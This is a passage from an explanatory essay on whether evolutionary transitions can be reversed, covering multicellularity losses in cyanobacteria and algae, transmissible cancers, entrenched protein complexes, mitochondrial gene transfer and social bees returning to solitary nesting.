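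Hammerschmidt, Landan and colleagues (2020), in *The Order of Trait Emergence in the Evolution of Cyanobacterial Multicellularity*, suspect that the second arrangement is an error called long-branch attraction, in which tree-building methods wrongly group lineages whose sequences have changed a lot. Uyeda, Harmon and Blank (2016), in *A Comprehensive Study of Cyanobacterial Morphological and Ecological Evolutionary Dynamics*, also found a set of cyanobacteria prone to this error. Most of the 273 gene trees that Hammerschmidt and colleagues compared supported a first split at *Gloeobacter*. But their method for tracing traits allowed each trait to evolve only once, though it could later be lost, so their study cannot show whether filaments had one origin or several.

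The number of losses inferred also depends on how researchers classify living strains. *To multicellularity and back again* (Strunecký, Kozlíková‐Zapomělová et al., 2026) described five single-celled species inside an otherwise filamentous order, and concluded that their ancestors had probably lost multicellularity. The 2011 study had counted one of the five, strain PCC 6802, as multicellular. Counting it as single-celled would probably add another loss to that study's tree. Neither label fits perfectly, because cells of this genus sometimes form chains of two or three.

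All these losses seem to have started from filaments of similar cells. The most complex cyanobacteria can make up to five types of cell, including heterocysts, which take nitrogen from the air when other sources run short. Heterocysts cannot reproduce. They supply neighbouring cells with nitrogen compounds and receive carbon compounds in return. In the tree by Schirrmeister and colleagues, the cyanobacteria that can make specialised cells form their own branch, which contains no single-celled species. We would expect this if specialisation made a return to single-celled life harder, but it is only one branch, so the absence could be due to chance.

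### A possible loss among the relatives of land plants

The closest living relatives of land plants are the zygnematophytes, a group of mostly single-celled green algae. In *The evolutionary origins of streptophyte multicellularity*, Darienko, Kunz and colleagues (2026) argue that the common ancestor of zygnematophytes and land plants was probably a branching filament, and that the zygnematophytes may then have reverted to single cells. This would be a larger change than the losses in cyanobacteria. Land plants and some of their other algal relatives have plasmodesmata, channels that connect neighbouring cells through their walls, but nobody has reported them in zygnematophytes.

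In *A deep genetic structure phylogenomically frames the closest algal relatives*, Bierenbroodspot, Kunz and colleagues (2026) built a tree from the active genes of 104 zygnematophytes, the algae most closely related to land plants. They estimated a 98.8% probability that the group's last common ancestor was single-celled, and found that filaments later evolved seven times. They could not determine the form of the older ancestor shared with land plants, so it remains uncertain whether the zygnematophytes' last common ancestor came from a lineage that had lost multicellularity or one that had never had it.

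Darienko and colleagues also suggest that connections between cells start a ratchet, because cells come to depend on what their neighbours do. They report several returns to single cells in another group of algae, the Klebsormidiophyceae, again assuming a multicellular ancestor. Filaments in that group have no plasmodesmata, and their cells stay together because the outer wall layers surround both daughters after each division. A cell in such a filament has less to lose by separating than one that exchanges substances through plasmodesmata.

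### Cancers that outlived their animals

The canine transmissible venereal tumour descends from the cells of a single dog that lived thousands of years ago. Living tumour cells pass from dog to dog, usually during mating, and grow into a new tumour. According to *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease*, researchers first transplanted the tumour between dogs in 1876. Later genetic tests showed that the tumours belong to one lineage. For example, they all carry the same piece of inserted DNA in front of the *c-myc* gene, which would be very unlikely if each tumour had arisen from its host's own cells.

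*Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* puts the tumour's age at about 11,000 years, while *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* gives 4,000 to 8,500. The tumour now occurs in at least 90 countries. *The changing global distribution and prevalence of canine transmissible venereal tumour* calls it the oldest known lineage of mammalian body cells, though its worldwide populations separated only within the last few hundred years.

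Tasmanian devils have two contagious facial cancers that spread when the animals bite each other. Biologists first saw one in 1996 and the other in 2014. The first has killed most of the devils in many areas. Clams, mussels and cockles have contagious cancers that resemble leukaemia and apparently spread through sea water. Genome comparisons suggest that one lineage, in soft-shell clams, is centuries old.

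Such escapes are rare. *The devil is in the details* (Storfer, Hohenlohe and colleagues, 2018) lists four known examples of transmissible cancer, including a tumour that had spread among laboratory hamsters. Human cancers do not normally pass between people. The few exceptions include cases in transplant patients with weakened immune systems and transmissions from mother to fetus.

One human cancer has nevertheless outlived its host by decades. In 1951, doctors took cells from the cervical tumour of Henrietta Lacks, an American patient who died later that year. The descendants of those cells, known as HeLa cells, still divide in laboratories around the world, and they grow so readily that they have often contaminated cultures of other cells. They reproduce on their own and have a different number of chromosomes from human cells. In 1991 the biologists Leigh Van Valen and Virginia Maiorana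 proposed that they were a new species, *Helacyton gartleri*, but few biologists have adopted the name.

### Whether the escaped cells are independent

These cells have become separate evolutionary lineages. They no longer depend on the survival of the body they came from, and selection acts on them directly. Their need for a host does not rule out calling them organisms, since a tapeworm also needs one. At a meeting described in *Fifth International Biannual Evolution and Ecology of Cancer Conference*, the biologist Beata Ujvari called contagious cancers "ultimate parasites".

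But they have not regained the independence of a free-living cell. The dog tumour gets food, oxygen and warmth from its host, and has to reach another dog before the host dies or the host's immune system destroys it. *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours* reports that the tumour usually grows, then stops growing or shrinks. It can also grow in close relatives of dogs, including foxes, wolves and coyotes.

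The tumour has acquired mitochondria from its host dogs at least five times, according to an analysis of 449 tumours. A likely reason is that the tumour reproduces without sex, so harmful mutations build up in its mitochondrial DNA, and mitochondria from a healthy dog can replace the damaged ones. Selection then removed harmful mutations from the captured DNA, which suggests that the tumour needs working mitochondria. Nobody knows whether it would have died out without these replacements.

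HeLa cells do not need another animal to live in, but they have a one-sided dependence on people. Laboratory workers imitate the conditions inside a body by giving the cells sugar, amino acids and growth signals, keeping them at body temperature and protecting them from microbes. Clam cancer cells come closer to living independently, because they survive for a time in the sea, but as far as anyone knows they multiply only inside a host.

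The dog tumour has had thousands of years, rather than one animal's lifetime, to accumulate the mutations it would need to live alone, but it has not produced a free-living form. This does not show that such a form is impossible, because selection has favoured cells that grow well in dogs and spread between them. A mutation that helped a cell live in pond water would bring no benefit until the cell could survive there, and might well disappear before then.

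### Cancer as a return to single-celled life

Some researchers think that even ordinary cancers are a partial return to single-celled life. *Is Cancer Metabolism an Atavism?* traces the idea to 1893 and its modern form to 2011 papers by Paul Davies and Charles Lineweaver, and by Mark Vincent. An atavism is the reappearance of an ancestral trait. On this view, animal cells still carry programmes that their single-celled ancestors used to survive harsh conditions. Genes that evolved later normally suppress these programmes, and cancer develops when they fail to do so.

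*How the evolution of multicellularity set the stage for cancer* lists similarities between cancer cells and single-celled organisms. Cancer cells compete with their neighbours, rely heavily on fermentation for energy, and have unstable genomes, as some microbes do under stress.

The ages of the genes provide more specific evidence. Biologists estimate a gene's age from the most distant relatives that have a recognisable version of it. A human gene that yeast also has probably existed before animals did, while a gene found only in animals is probably younger. *Evolution of oncogenic signatures of mutation hotspots in tyrosine kinases* cites a study of seven types of cancer in which tumours shifted towards using genes of single-celled origin. *Cellular Biogenetic Law and Its Distortion by Protein Interactions* adds that genes from the multicellular era are less active in cancers.

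A simpler explanation for this pattern is that any cell that divides quickly makes heavy use of the genes for copying DNA, making proteins and dividing, which are very old. A cell that stops doing its specialised job also has less use for genes that evolved with animal tissues. A fair test would compare tumours with healthy tissue that divides equally fast, such as the lining of the gut. Estimates of a gene's age can also be wrong, because a gene that changes quickly may look younger than it is if its distant relatives are no longer recognisable.

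Supporters also disagree about what cancer cells return to. Jézéquel and Campone (2018), in *Comment on ‘How the evolution of multicellularity set the stage for cancer’*, found the idea useful but wanted the cellular state of cancer cells clarified. *Stepping From Modeling Cancer Plasticity to the Philosophy of Cancer* describes a version in which a tumour returns to a disorganised colony that cannot reproduce itself, a stage before stable animal bodies. Such a tumour would not be a revertant.

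The hypothesis still has support, and *The “Selfish Cell”* argues that it fits well with the view of cancer as a breakdown of cooperation between cells. However, the gene-age studies are weak evidence about reversion. They mostly concern genes that healthy bodies still use, and they do not show that tumours recover abilities that only a free-living cell needs, such as catching bacteria for food.

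### Which kinds of complexity have been undone

| Lineage | Multicellular ancestor | What the descendant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fungal yeasts | Filaments, possibly with fruiting bodies | Many species live freely |
| Single-celled cyanobacteria | Filaments of similar cells | Lives freely |
| Zygnematophytes | Possibly branching filaments | Lives freely |
| Contagious cancers | Animals with many types of cell | A living host |
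| HeLa cells | A human | A laboratory culture |

Multicellularity is therefore reversible in at least some lineages, and the single-celled descendants can thrive for hundreds of millions of years. The clearest returns to free-living single cells began with filaments in which most cells could still feed themselves and divide. In none of these cases did a free-living single cell descend from ancestors with tissues or permanently sterile body cells.

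Lineages can return to single cells even after a long history in groups. If the dates for cyanobacteria are right, at least 350 million years passed between the first filaments and the switch back to single cells. If a ratchet made reversal steadily harder over time, those cells should have lost the ability to return long before then.

The way these filaments reproduce makes their return to single cells more surprising. They grow and break into shorter filaments, and in the model by Ratcliff and colleagues, ratcheting mutations spread most readily in this life cycle. In the cyanobacteria that returned, such mutations may have been rare, or their effects too small to outweigh the advantages of living alone. If each cell in a filament still photosynthesises and divides for itself, its neighbours can take over few of its tasks, so it can lose few abilities without harm.

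## Protein complexes and mitochondria

A part can lose its independence even if its partner does nothing useful for it. The clearest evidence comes from proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into compact shapes. Most proteins work in complexes of two or more chains. For many long-lasting complexes, nobody has found a function that a single protein could not perform, though biologists usually assume that one exists. Researchers can test this assumption by inferring an ancient protein's sequence from its living descendants, making the protein and measuring what it does.

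### The hydrophobic ratchet

Hochberg, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed in *A hydrophobic ratchet entrenches molecular complexes* that proteins can become stuck together even if this never provides a benefit. Their mechanism only requires a change to be harmless in the group, whereas Type 1 ratcheting assumes that the change is useful there.

The process starts with a protein that works alone, surrounded by water. Some amino acids are hydrophobic, meaning they repel water. Too many of them on an exposed surface make a protein unstable or cause it to clump, so selection keeps them scarce there. *An Assessment of Quaternary Structure Functionality in Homomer Protein Complexes* (Abrusán and Foguet, 2023) reports that they make up only 10 to 20 per cent of exposed surfaces.

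A chance mutation then makes two copies of the protein stick together, which hides the surface where they meet. Hydrophobic amino acids are now harmless there, and mutations often produce them, so they build up. If a later mutation separates the pair, it exposes a surface that has become too hydrophobic for a protein on its own. Selection removes that mutation, so the pair persists even if pairing has no function.

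Suppose the hidden surface has 40 amino acids, of which 6 (15 per cent) were hydrophobic when the pair formed. If each non-hydrophobic amino acid mutates to a hydrophobic one at two-thirds the rate of the reverse change, the hydrophobic share drifts towards (2/3)/(2/3 + 1), or 40 per cent. That would be 16 amino acids, ten more than the solitary ancestor had. Replacing any one of the ten would bring no benefit while the pair lasted, so selection would not make the protein better suited to existing alone.

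### Steroid receptors that pair without a detectable benefit

Hochberg and colleagues tested the idea on steroid receptors, proteins that switch on genes when they bind a hormone. Oestrogen receptors form pairs through a large surface on the part that binds the hormone. In receptors for other steroid hormones, such as testosterone and cortisol, this part does not form pairs. The researchers reconstructed the common ancestor of both groups, which existed more than 500 million years ago, and a later ancestor of the second group.

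The older protein formed pairs, but the researchers could not detect any way the contact surface helped it function. Exposing that surface made the protein less stable and caused it to clump. The laboratory tests could have missed a small benefit in a living animal, but they showed that separating the pairs would be harmful for a reason unrelated to the protein's function as a receptor.

The later ancestor no longer needed a partner. It had an extra tail, absent from oestrogen receptors, that folded back and covered the old contact surface, so the lineage could stop pairing without first losing its hydrophobic patch. When the researchers deleted the tail, the protein did not start pairing again. The tail had itself become entrenched, and the protein now depended on it instead of on a partner.

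### How many complexes are useless

Hochberg and colleagues found signs of long-term hydrophobic entrenchment in most of the hundreds of families of protein complexes in a database. An entrenched complex can still be useful. Georg Hochberg, the study's lead author, pointed out in the Max Planck Society's *Molecular time travel* that the ratchet also acts on complexes with important functions and makes them harder to lose. A very hydrophobic contact surface is evidence that separating the proteins would do harm, whether or not the complex has a function.

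Abrusán and Foguet estimated how often pairing is useless in 992 proteins that form pairs of identical chains and also bind some other molecule. Pairing is probably useful in the vast majority of proteins whose two chains form the binding site together. When each chain has a complete binding site and the contact surface between the chains is small or medium-sized, pairing probably contributes nothing in about 35 per cent of proteins, and possibly in as many as 42 per cent.

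In most of the proteins, amino acids that touch across the contact surface tended to change together during evolution, a sign that selection maintained a good fit. But selection would favour a tight fit even in a useless pair, because a loose one would expose the hydrophobic patch, so we cannot tell from this whether the pair is useful.

Abrusán and Foguet also compared the amino acids in the contact surfaces of human proteins with those that new mutations produce there. The two roughly matched, as the ratchet predicts, but the correlation was weak. Cysteine, a reactive amino acid, was about four times as common among the new mutations as in the surfaces. Selection evidently still removes some changes from these hidden surfaces.

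### A ring that came to need a third protein

Two proteins can also come to need each other by losing different abilities. *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed how this happened in a pump that acidifies compartments inside the cell by moving protons into them. All eukaryotes have this pump, which includes a rotating ring of proteins. In animals and most other eukaryotes, the ring contains one copy of the protein Vma16 and several copies of Vma3. In fungi, the ring also needs a third protein, Vma11.

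Estimates of the ring's size have changed. Finnigan and colleagues put it at six proteins, *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* gives eight, and *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* gives ten. The experiments do not depend on the exact number.

Vma3 and Vma11 come from a single gene that duplicated before the last common ancestor of all fungi, which lived about 800 million years ago. The researchers used 139 sequences from living species to infer the protein this gene made before it duplicated. They put the ancestral protein into yeast lacking Vma3, Vma11 or both, and grew the yeast in high calcium, which yeast cannot survive without a working pump.

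The ancestral protein restored growth in yeast that lacked either Vma3 or Vma11, and partly restored it in yeast that lacked both. The researchers also reconstructed Vma3 and Vma11 as they were in the last common ancestor of fungi. By then, the two proteins could no longer replace each other.

The ring could not close without both the early Vma3 and the early Vma11, because each could fit in only some positions. The researchers fused proteins to Vma16 so that each could occupy only one side of it. The ancestral protein worked on either side, but the early Vma3 worked only on the clockwise side and the early Vma11 only on the anticlockwise side.

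Single mutations accounted for much of this change. The lineages leading to Vma3 and Vma11 had accumulated 25 and 31 amino-acid changes, respectively. When the researchers put one of the Vma11 changes into the ancestral protein, the protein could no longer replace Vma3. One of the Vma3 changes greatly reduced the ancestral protein's ability to replace Vma11. Just after the duplication, a cell could have lost either copy without harm, but it needed both once each had lost a different ability.

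### Constructive neutral evolution as an argument

The proton pump is a standard example for constructive neutral evolution, the theory that organisms can become more complex through changes that do not make them fitter. A neutral change has too little effect on fitness for selection to favour or remove it. The argument has three premises:

1. Excess capacity. The cell contains something it does not strictly need, such as a second copy of a gene or a protein that happens to be able to do an extra job.
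2. A chance interaction. This spare part, B, happens to interact with another part, A, in a way that would make up for certain defects in A.
3. A bias towards losing independence. More of the likely mutations make A depend on B than restore its independence.

If all three are true, A will tend to acquire defects that B hides, and the cell will then need B. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* calls the result an "accidental dependency". Selection favours none of the steps that create this dependency, but preserves it by removing cells that lose B once A needs it.

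There is good evidence that chance interactions between proteins are common. *Simple mechanisms for the evolution of protein complexity* (Pillai, Hochberg and Thornton, 2022) describes an experiment on 12 unrelated proteins that normally form small complexes. Changing one to three surface amino acids made all 12 assemble into long fibres, and four of them needed only a single change. Symmetry helps, because when a protein pairs with a copy of itself, a mutation appears on both sides of the contact. Human proteins produced inside the bacterium *E. coli* also stick to its proteins, although the two sets of proteins have not shared a cell for billions of years.

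The third premise is that further dependence is more likely than a return to independence. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* argues that restoring independence requires reversing the particular mutation that removed it, whereas many mutations can add further dependence. If one mutation would restore independence and 100 equally likely ones would each add a new dependence, and all were neutral, the restoring mutation would have a 1 in 101 chance of spreading first. *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis* also treats a return to independence as possible but less likely than further dependence.

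### Why neutrality should not be the default

Doolittle (2012) conceded in *A ratchet for protein complexity*, a commentary on the proton-pump study, that nobody can rule out some subtle advantage in the more complex ring, but called neutrality "the most justifiable default hypothesis". There are several reasons not to treat neutrality as the default.

Selection can act on benefits too small for a growth test to detect. In a population of ten million cells, a new neutral mutation has a 1 in 10 million chance of eventually spreading to every cell. A mutation that raises fitness by one part in 100,000, too little for an ordinary laboratory test to detect, has a chance of about 2 in 100,000, which is 200 times higher. The neutral explanation is therefore more likely only if neutral mutations that create the dependence are more than 200 times as common as slightly beneficial ones that do the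 same. They may well be, but researchers need to show this in each case.

The proton pump data are also consistent with specialisation having been beneficial. The mutation that stopped the ancestral protein from replacing Vma3 made it better at replacing Vma11, and yeast growth in that test rose from two plus signs to four on the researchers' rough scale. Such a mutation could have spread because it improved one copy while the other copy still did the other job. The test used modern yeast, whose other proteins have evolved alongside the modern Vma11, so the improvement may not have existed in the ancient cell. Finnigan and colleagues accept that specialisation could have raised fitness, although they found no evidence that Vma11 had gained a new function.

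*Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* found at least eight other duplications that resemble the split between Vma3 and Vma11. This suggests that the change happens easily, but either neutral evolution or selection for specialists could produce this repetition.

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood of vertebrates, is a counterexample. It has four chains and evolved from a protein with two. Pillai and colleagues report that two ancient mutations were enough to turn the reconstructed two-chain protein into a four-chain one. The same mutations meant that binding oxygen at one site made binding at the others easier. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* considers the earlier pairing of single chains possibly neutral but says that the step from two chains to four immediately brought useful new properties. Assuming neutrality by default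 would therefore have been wrong for that step.

Extra parts can also reduce fitness, because a cell has to copy an additional gene and make its protein. Selection removes even a slightly harmful gene if the population is large enough, so neutral explanations are more plausible in organisms with small populations, where chance has more influence. The experiments on steroid receptors and the proton pump show that dependence can arise without a detectable benefit. They don't show how often it arose that way, and researchers have reconstructed the history of only a few complexes.

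### The genes that left the mitochondrion

Mitochondria differ from these proteins because they supply energy, which makes their partnership with the cell useful, at least today. But this usefulness does not explain why mitochondria lost the ability to live without the cell, or show whether each gene loss or transfer was beneficial.

The human mitochondrion has only 37 genes. Thirteen code for proteins, and the other 24 produce RNA molecules that the mitochondrion uses to make those proteins. More than 1,100 other kinds of protein work in mitochondria, and all of their genes are in the nucleus. The cell makes these proteins outside the mitochondrion and then imports them into it. By comparison, even the smallest known genomes of free-living bacteria have more than a thousand genes.

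Some of the missing genes were lost because the host cell already performed their functions, and others moved to the nucleus. The number that moved is hard to establish. According to *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria*, about half of eukaryotic genes are related to those of the Asgard archaea, the closest known relatives of the host cell. Of the genes related to bacteria, only 4 to 7 per cent trace to the Alphaproteobacteria, the group from which mitochondria came. Many other genes came from bacteria that never became organelles. Some of the proteins a mitochondrion now imports may therefore never have been encoded in its genome, and a mitochondrion that recovered every gene it transferred might still lack some that it needs.

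A gene moves from the mitochondrion to the nucleus in stages. First, a mitochondrion breaks down and a piece of its DNA ends up in a chromosome. The gene then needs new control sequences that switch it on in the nucleus, and usually a tag that directs its protein back into the mitochondrion. At that point the cell has two working copies and can lose either. If it loses the mitochondrial copy, the mitochondrion depends on the nucleus for that protein.

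Genes rarely move back because DNA seldom travels from the nucleus to the mitochondria. A cell can survive when one of its many mitochondria bursts, but it rarely survives losing its only nucleus. Mitochondria also have machinery for importing proteins but do not routinely take up genes from the nucleus. In 1990, the geneticists Peter Thorsness and Thomas Fox measured how often a small ring of DNA moved in each direction in brewer's yeast. It moved from the mitochondria to the nucleus about twice per 100,000 cells in each generation, and at least 100,000 times less often in the opposite direction.

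A gene that did get back into the mitochondrion would need control sequences that work there, and in animals it would also have to be written in a slightly different genetic code. For example, the three-letter sequence UGA marks the end of a protein in the main genetic code of human cells, but in their mitochondria it codes for the amino acid tryptophan.

### Neutral and adaptive accounts of gene transfer

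The three premises of the neutral account apply to this movement of DNA. The excess capacity is the second copy of the gene, the chance interaction is the cell's ability to deliver the nuclear copy's protein to the mitochondrion, and the bias is that DNA moves only one way. If the cell loses the nuclear copy, the mitochondrion still has its own, and another copy may reach the nucleus later, but losing the mitochondrial copy is nearly permanent. Suppose the cell is equally likely to lose either copy each time it has two working ones. The gene's chance of still being in the mitochondrion after ten such rounds is then 1 in 2^10, or about 1 in 1,000, even though neither location is better.

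In adaptive accounts, genes work better in the nucleus or take fewer resources to maintain there. Most mitochondria pass on their DNA without sexual reshuffling, so harmful mutations can build up through Muller's ratchet, while sex separates good copies of nuclear genes from bad ones. A human cell may contain hundreds or thousands of copies of its mitochondrial DNA but needs only two copies of most nuclear genes. A smaller mitochondrial genome takes fewer resources to copy, and a mitochondrion that copies its DNA faster may outcompete others in the same cell.

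Both accounts predict that genes will move mainly to the nucleus, so we cannot choose between them from the direction of transfer alone. Flowering plants provide a better test of the idea that transfer is favoured because it reduces harmful mutations. Their mitochondrial DNA mutates more slowly than their nuclear DNA, yet several plant lineages have transferred genes to the nucleus fairly recently. A lower mutation rate is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for transfer in plants, although it could still matter in animals, whose mitochondrial DNA usually mutates much faster than their nuclear DNA. The saving in DNA could favour transfer in both plants and animals.

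The genes that stayed in the mitochondrion may have stayed for other reasons. Several of the 13 proteins they encode in humans are very hydrophobic and would be hard to carry through the cell and into the mitochondrion. Another proposal is that a mitochondrion needs some genes close by to adjust its energy production quickly. The change in the genetic code has since made these genes harder to move, because the rest of the cell would misread most of them. The division of genes between the two partners can therefore persist for reasons unrelated to how it arose.

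### A host that lost its mitochondria

In most eukaryotes the dependence is mutual, because the cell dies without its mitochondria. But some hosts have come to need them much less. Where oxygen is scarce, mitochondria cannot produce energy in the usual way, and several lineages have kept only a reduced form. *Evidence for an Independent Hydrogenosome-to-Mitosome Transition in the CL3 Lineage of Fornicates* describes a range of these reduced forms. The smallest, in the intestinal parasite *Giardia*, no longer supplies the cell with energy.

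*Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled relative of *Giardia* that lives in the guts of animals, has gone further and lost its mitochondria completely. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, an account by some of the discoverers, explains that nobody had seen a mitochondrion in it under an electron microscope. Reduced mitochondria are easy to overlook, so the researchers also searched its genome for genes for mitochondrial proteins and found none.

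A gene might seem to be missing only because the genome sequence is incomplete. Treitli, Peña-Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *High quality genome assembly of the amitochondriate eukaryote Monocercomonoides exilis*, note that about 1.5 per cent of the first genome sequence was unknown bases, and they produced a much more continuous version. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* (2023) then confirmed the loss of mitochondria in *Monocercomonoides* and two related species. Gaps in the data are unlikely to have hidden the same genes in all three. The simplest explanation is a single loss in their common ancestor about 100 million years ago.

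*Monocercomonoides* gets energy by breaking down sugar without oxygen, a process that takes place outside mitochondria in other eukaryotes too. It was harder to replace the mitochondrion's role in making iron–sulphur clusters, small groups of atoms that many essential proteins need. *Monocercomonoides* makes them with a set of bacterial proteins called the SUF system. According to *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata*, an ancestor probably acquired the genes for this system from bacteria before the mitochondrion disappeared. The evidence is that a close relative, *Paratrimastix pyriformis*, has both the SUF system and a reduced mitochondrion.

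For a time, then, the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* had two ways of making the clusters, and the spare system allowed them to lose the mitochondrion altogether. Excess capacity can therefore end a dependence, though it created one in the proton pump, where a spare copy allowed each protein to lose an ability until the cell needed both.

The host could survive without mitochondria because it still had most of the genes it needed to feed, grow and divide, including any useful ones that had come from the mitochondrion. It could also acquire replacement genes from other organisms. The mitochondrion, however, had lost most of its genes and imported nearly all its proteins from the cell. Biologists know of no mitochondrion whose descendants lived independently again, and when the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* no longer needed their mitochondria, the mitochondria in that lineage died out.

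The host still has a nucleus and the other features of a complex cell, so it did not revert to the kind of cell that existed before the merger. It now lives in animals' guts. It lost the need for one partner after living with that partner for a long time, as the steroid receptor did when it evolved a tail.

Such an exit seems to be very rare even for the host, since this is the only complete loss of mitochondria that biologists have found. Having a substitute does not guarantee the loss, since *Paratrimastix pyriformis*, which lives freely in low-oxygen water, has the SUF system but still keeps its reduced mitochondria. They may do another necessary job, or the lineage may not have lost them yet.

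## Social insects that returned to solitary life, and those that did not

Insects have evolved social colonies many times, whereas cells acquired mitochondria only once. Some descendants of social insects nest alone again, so biologists can compare them with lineages that stayed social. Most of the evidence comes from eusocial colonies, in which adults of at least two generations share a nest, raise the young together and leave most of the breeding to one or a few individuals.

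### Helpers and permanent workers

Castes are groups of colony members that specialise in breeding or in helping. In some species the castes differ mainly in behaviour. *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return* (Boomsma and Gawne, 2018) gives the example of *Polistes* paper wasps, in which a dominant female suppresses the other females' ovaries. Their ovaries can recover, and if the dominant female disappears, another takes over breeding.

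In most ants, the difference between queens and workers is physical and permanent by adulthood. Workers are smaller than queens and have no wings, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Hormonal Control of Caste Determination in Ants* (2024), and they usually lack the organ queens use to store sperm. In 1910, the entomologist William Morton Wheeler compared queens to the germ line and workers to the soma.

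In ants, bees and wasps, unfertilised eggs develop into males and fertilised eggs into females. A worker that cannot mate may still lay eggs, but in nearly all species she can have only sons, so unlike a *Polistes* helper, she cannot found a lineage by herself.

### Sweat bees that nest alone again

About 800 of the roughly 4,500 species of sweat bee are eusocial. *The Significance of Genetic Relatedness and Nest Sharing on the Worker‐Worker Similarity* describes their yearly cycle. In spring, a queen builds a nest alone and stocks it with food for her first larvae, which become workers a few weeks later and help raise the next brood. Most colonies have 2 to 12 workers, and every adult female can mate and breed if there is no queen.

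A lineage with this life cycle can become solitary by dropping the worker brood, so that the first young to hatch become breeders. The queen needs no new skill, because she already nests alone in spring. Kocher and Paxton (2014), in *Comparative methods offer powerful insights into social evolution in bees*, list six sweat bee species in which some females nest socially and others alone. Many species produce no workers at high altitudes and latitudes, probably because the summer is too short for a second brood.

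A change of diet can have the same effect. In *One Giant Leap* (2008), the biologist Edward O. Wilson discussed two sweat bee species that had switched from the pollen of many plants to that of a few. This shortened their foraging season, so mothers and adult daughters no longer overlapped, and both species became solitary.

William Wcislo and Bryan Danforth reviewed losses of social behaviour in 1997. In 2002, Danforth used family trees to infer that eusociality arose three times in sweat bees and was lost as many as 12 times. Jones, Rubin and colleagues (2023), in *Convergent and complementary selection shaped gains and losses of eusociality*, also give a dozen losses, but only two origins. As with the cyanobacteria, the estimated number of losses depends on how many origins biologists infer and how they classify borderline species, in this case those that nest both socially and alone.

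Jones and colleagues compared the genomes of species that represent both origins and six of the losses. In the lineages that had become solitary, they found 443 genes under relaxed selection, meaning that selection removed fewer of the mutations in those genes. They found no gene in which selection had favoured changes in all six lineages, and so no sign of a shared adaptation to solitary life, although each lineage could have relied on different genes.

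Social lineages also had 305 genes under relaxed selection. If any of these genes mattered more to a bee nesting alone, their decay could have made it harder to return to solitary life, but bees still returned a dozen times.

Other bees have also returned to solitary life. *The Antiquity and Evolutionary History of Social Behavior in Bees* concludes that orchid bees, which are mostly solitary, descend from a social ancestor they share with honeybees and bumblebees. That ancestor probably had no physically distinct castes. *A Mid-Cretaceous Origin of Sociality in Xylocopine Bees* infers that solitary nesting re-evolved at least four times among carpenter bees and their relatives, a group in which true workers evolved only twice.

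### The point of no return

Wilson suggested in the early 1970s that social evolution has a point of no return. In 2005 he and fellow ant specialist Bert Hölldobler described it as the stage at which reversion becomes "impossible, or at least difficult and uncommon". They thought species probably reached it when an anatomically distinct worker caste evolved. Kocher and Paxton add that the decisive change may be the workers' loss of reproductive abilities.

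Boomsma and Gawne set a stricter threshold, which a lineage crosses only when every helper belongs to a physical caste that never mates. Some termites have permanent soldiers, but other colony members can still become breeders, so these species have not crossed it. They name four lineages that have: ants, higher termites, hornets and yellowjackets, and a group of bees that includes honeybees, stingless bees and bumblebees.

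In their account, insects can't return to solitary life at this point because no individual can do everything a solitary insect must. Workers cannot mate, and queens can evolve to rely on workers for food and protection. Each caste then adapts to the other, which makes the dependence mutual and harder to reverse.

Boomsma and Gawne argue that only families with one mother and one father could reach this threshold. They use Hamilton's rule, which predicts that selection favours helping when b × r_s is greater than c × r_o. The term b is the number of extra siblings a helper raises, c is the number of offspring she gives up, and r_s and r_o are her genetic relatedness to siblings and offspring. With one father, both relatedness values average 0.5, so selection favours helping whenever b is greater than c. If the mother mates equally with two males, r_s falls to 0.375, and a helper has to raise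 more than four extra siblings for every three offspring she gives up. A small advantage to helping could therefore last long enough for permanent castes to evolve only if females kept to one mate.

Some lineages dropped this condition after they had crossed the threshold. Honeybee queens, for example, now mate with many males, yet honeybees have remained social, as we would expect if permanent castes had become entrenched.

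Boomsma and Gawne include irreversibility in their definition of a major transition, although they also call it an assumption that biologists should test. To test it fairly, biologists have to identify the threshold from anatomy alone, then look for lineages that crossed it and later returned to solitary life.

The other difficulty is that a return to solitary life could begin with a queen rather than a worker. A colony's genes pass mainly through its queens, just as those of *Volvox* pass through its reproductive cells. A queen whose daughters all developed into queens could start a solitary lineage even if workers had lost every reproductive organ. In many ant species, the founding queen hunts for food and raises her first brood without help. A honeybee queen could not do this, because honeybees start new colonies in swarms that include workers. Whether a species can return to solitary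 life may therefore depend more on which abilities its queens have lost than on what its workers have lost.

### Bees that could leave but have not

The allodapine bees are the clearest evidence that a lineage can stay social without permanent workers. Their colonies rarely have more than ten females, and in almost every species all the females can nest and breed independently. No species has become solitary, although Chenoweth, Tierney and colleagues (2007), in *Social complexity in bees is not sufficient to explain lack of reversions*, estimate that these bees have been social for at least 40 million years.

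Only one species in the group, *Halterapis nigrinervis*, was thought to have lost social living, and the evidence came from just 11 nests. Chenoweth and colleagues collected 52 nests and found two or more females in 54 per cent of them. Nests with one female held an average of 0.75 young, those with two held 2.13, and those with four held 3.50. This larger sample leaves the group with no known losses, which is a reason for caution about losses elsewhere that are based on a few observations.

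Chenoweth and colleagues think allodapines stay social because of how they house their young. A sweat bee stocks a cell with all the food a larva needs and then seals the cell, so the larva has some protection and can finish growing even if its mother dies. Allodapines raise their larvae in an open tunnel and feed them as they grow. When a lone mother forages, predators can reach the brood, and if she dies, the larvae starve. A second female in the nest reduces both risks.

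In this explanation, allodapines have lost nothing that solitary life requires. Females that revert to solitary life could arise at any time, but they would leave fewer descendants than females in groups. Evidence from carpenter bees supports this explanation. They are the allodapines' closest relatives, but they close off their cells, and they have returned to solitary nesting several times.

Ants, termites and social wasps also raise their young in open chambers, so the same danger could explain why they have stayed social. The danger would have to be severe, because some solitary wasps manage with a similar arrangement. Wilson describes one, *Ammophila pubescens*, that repeatedly reopens its burrows to bring caterpillars to its larvae. It loses many eggs to parasitic flies as a result, but it still lives alone.

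### Ants whose workers can mate

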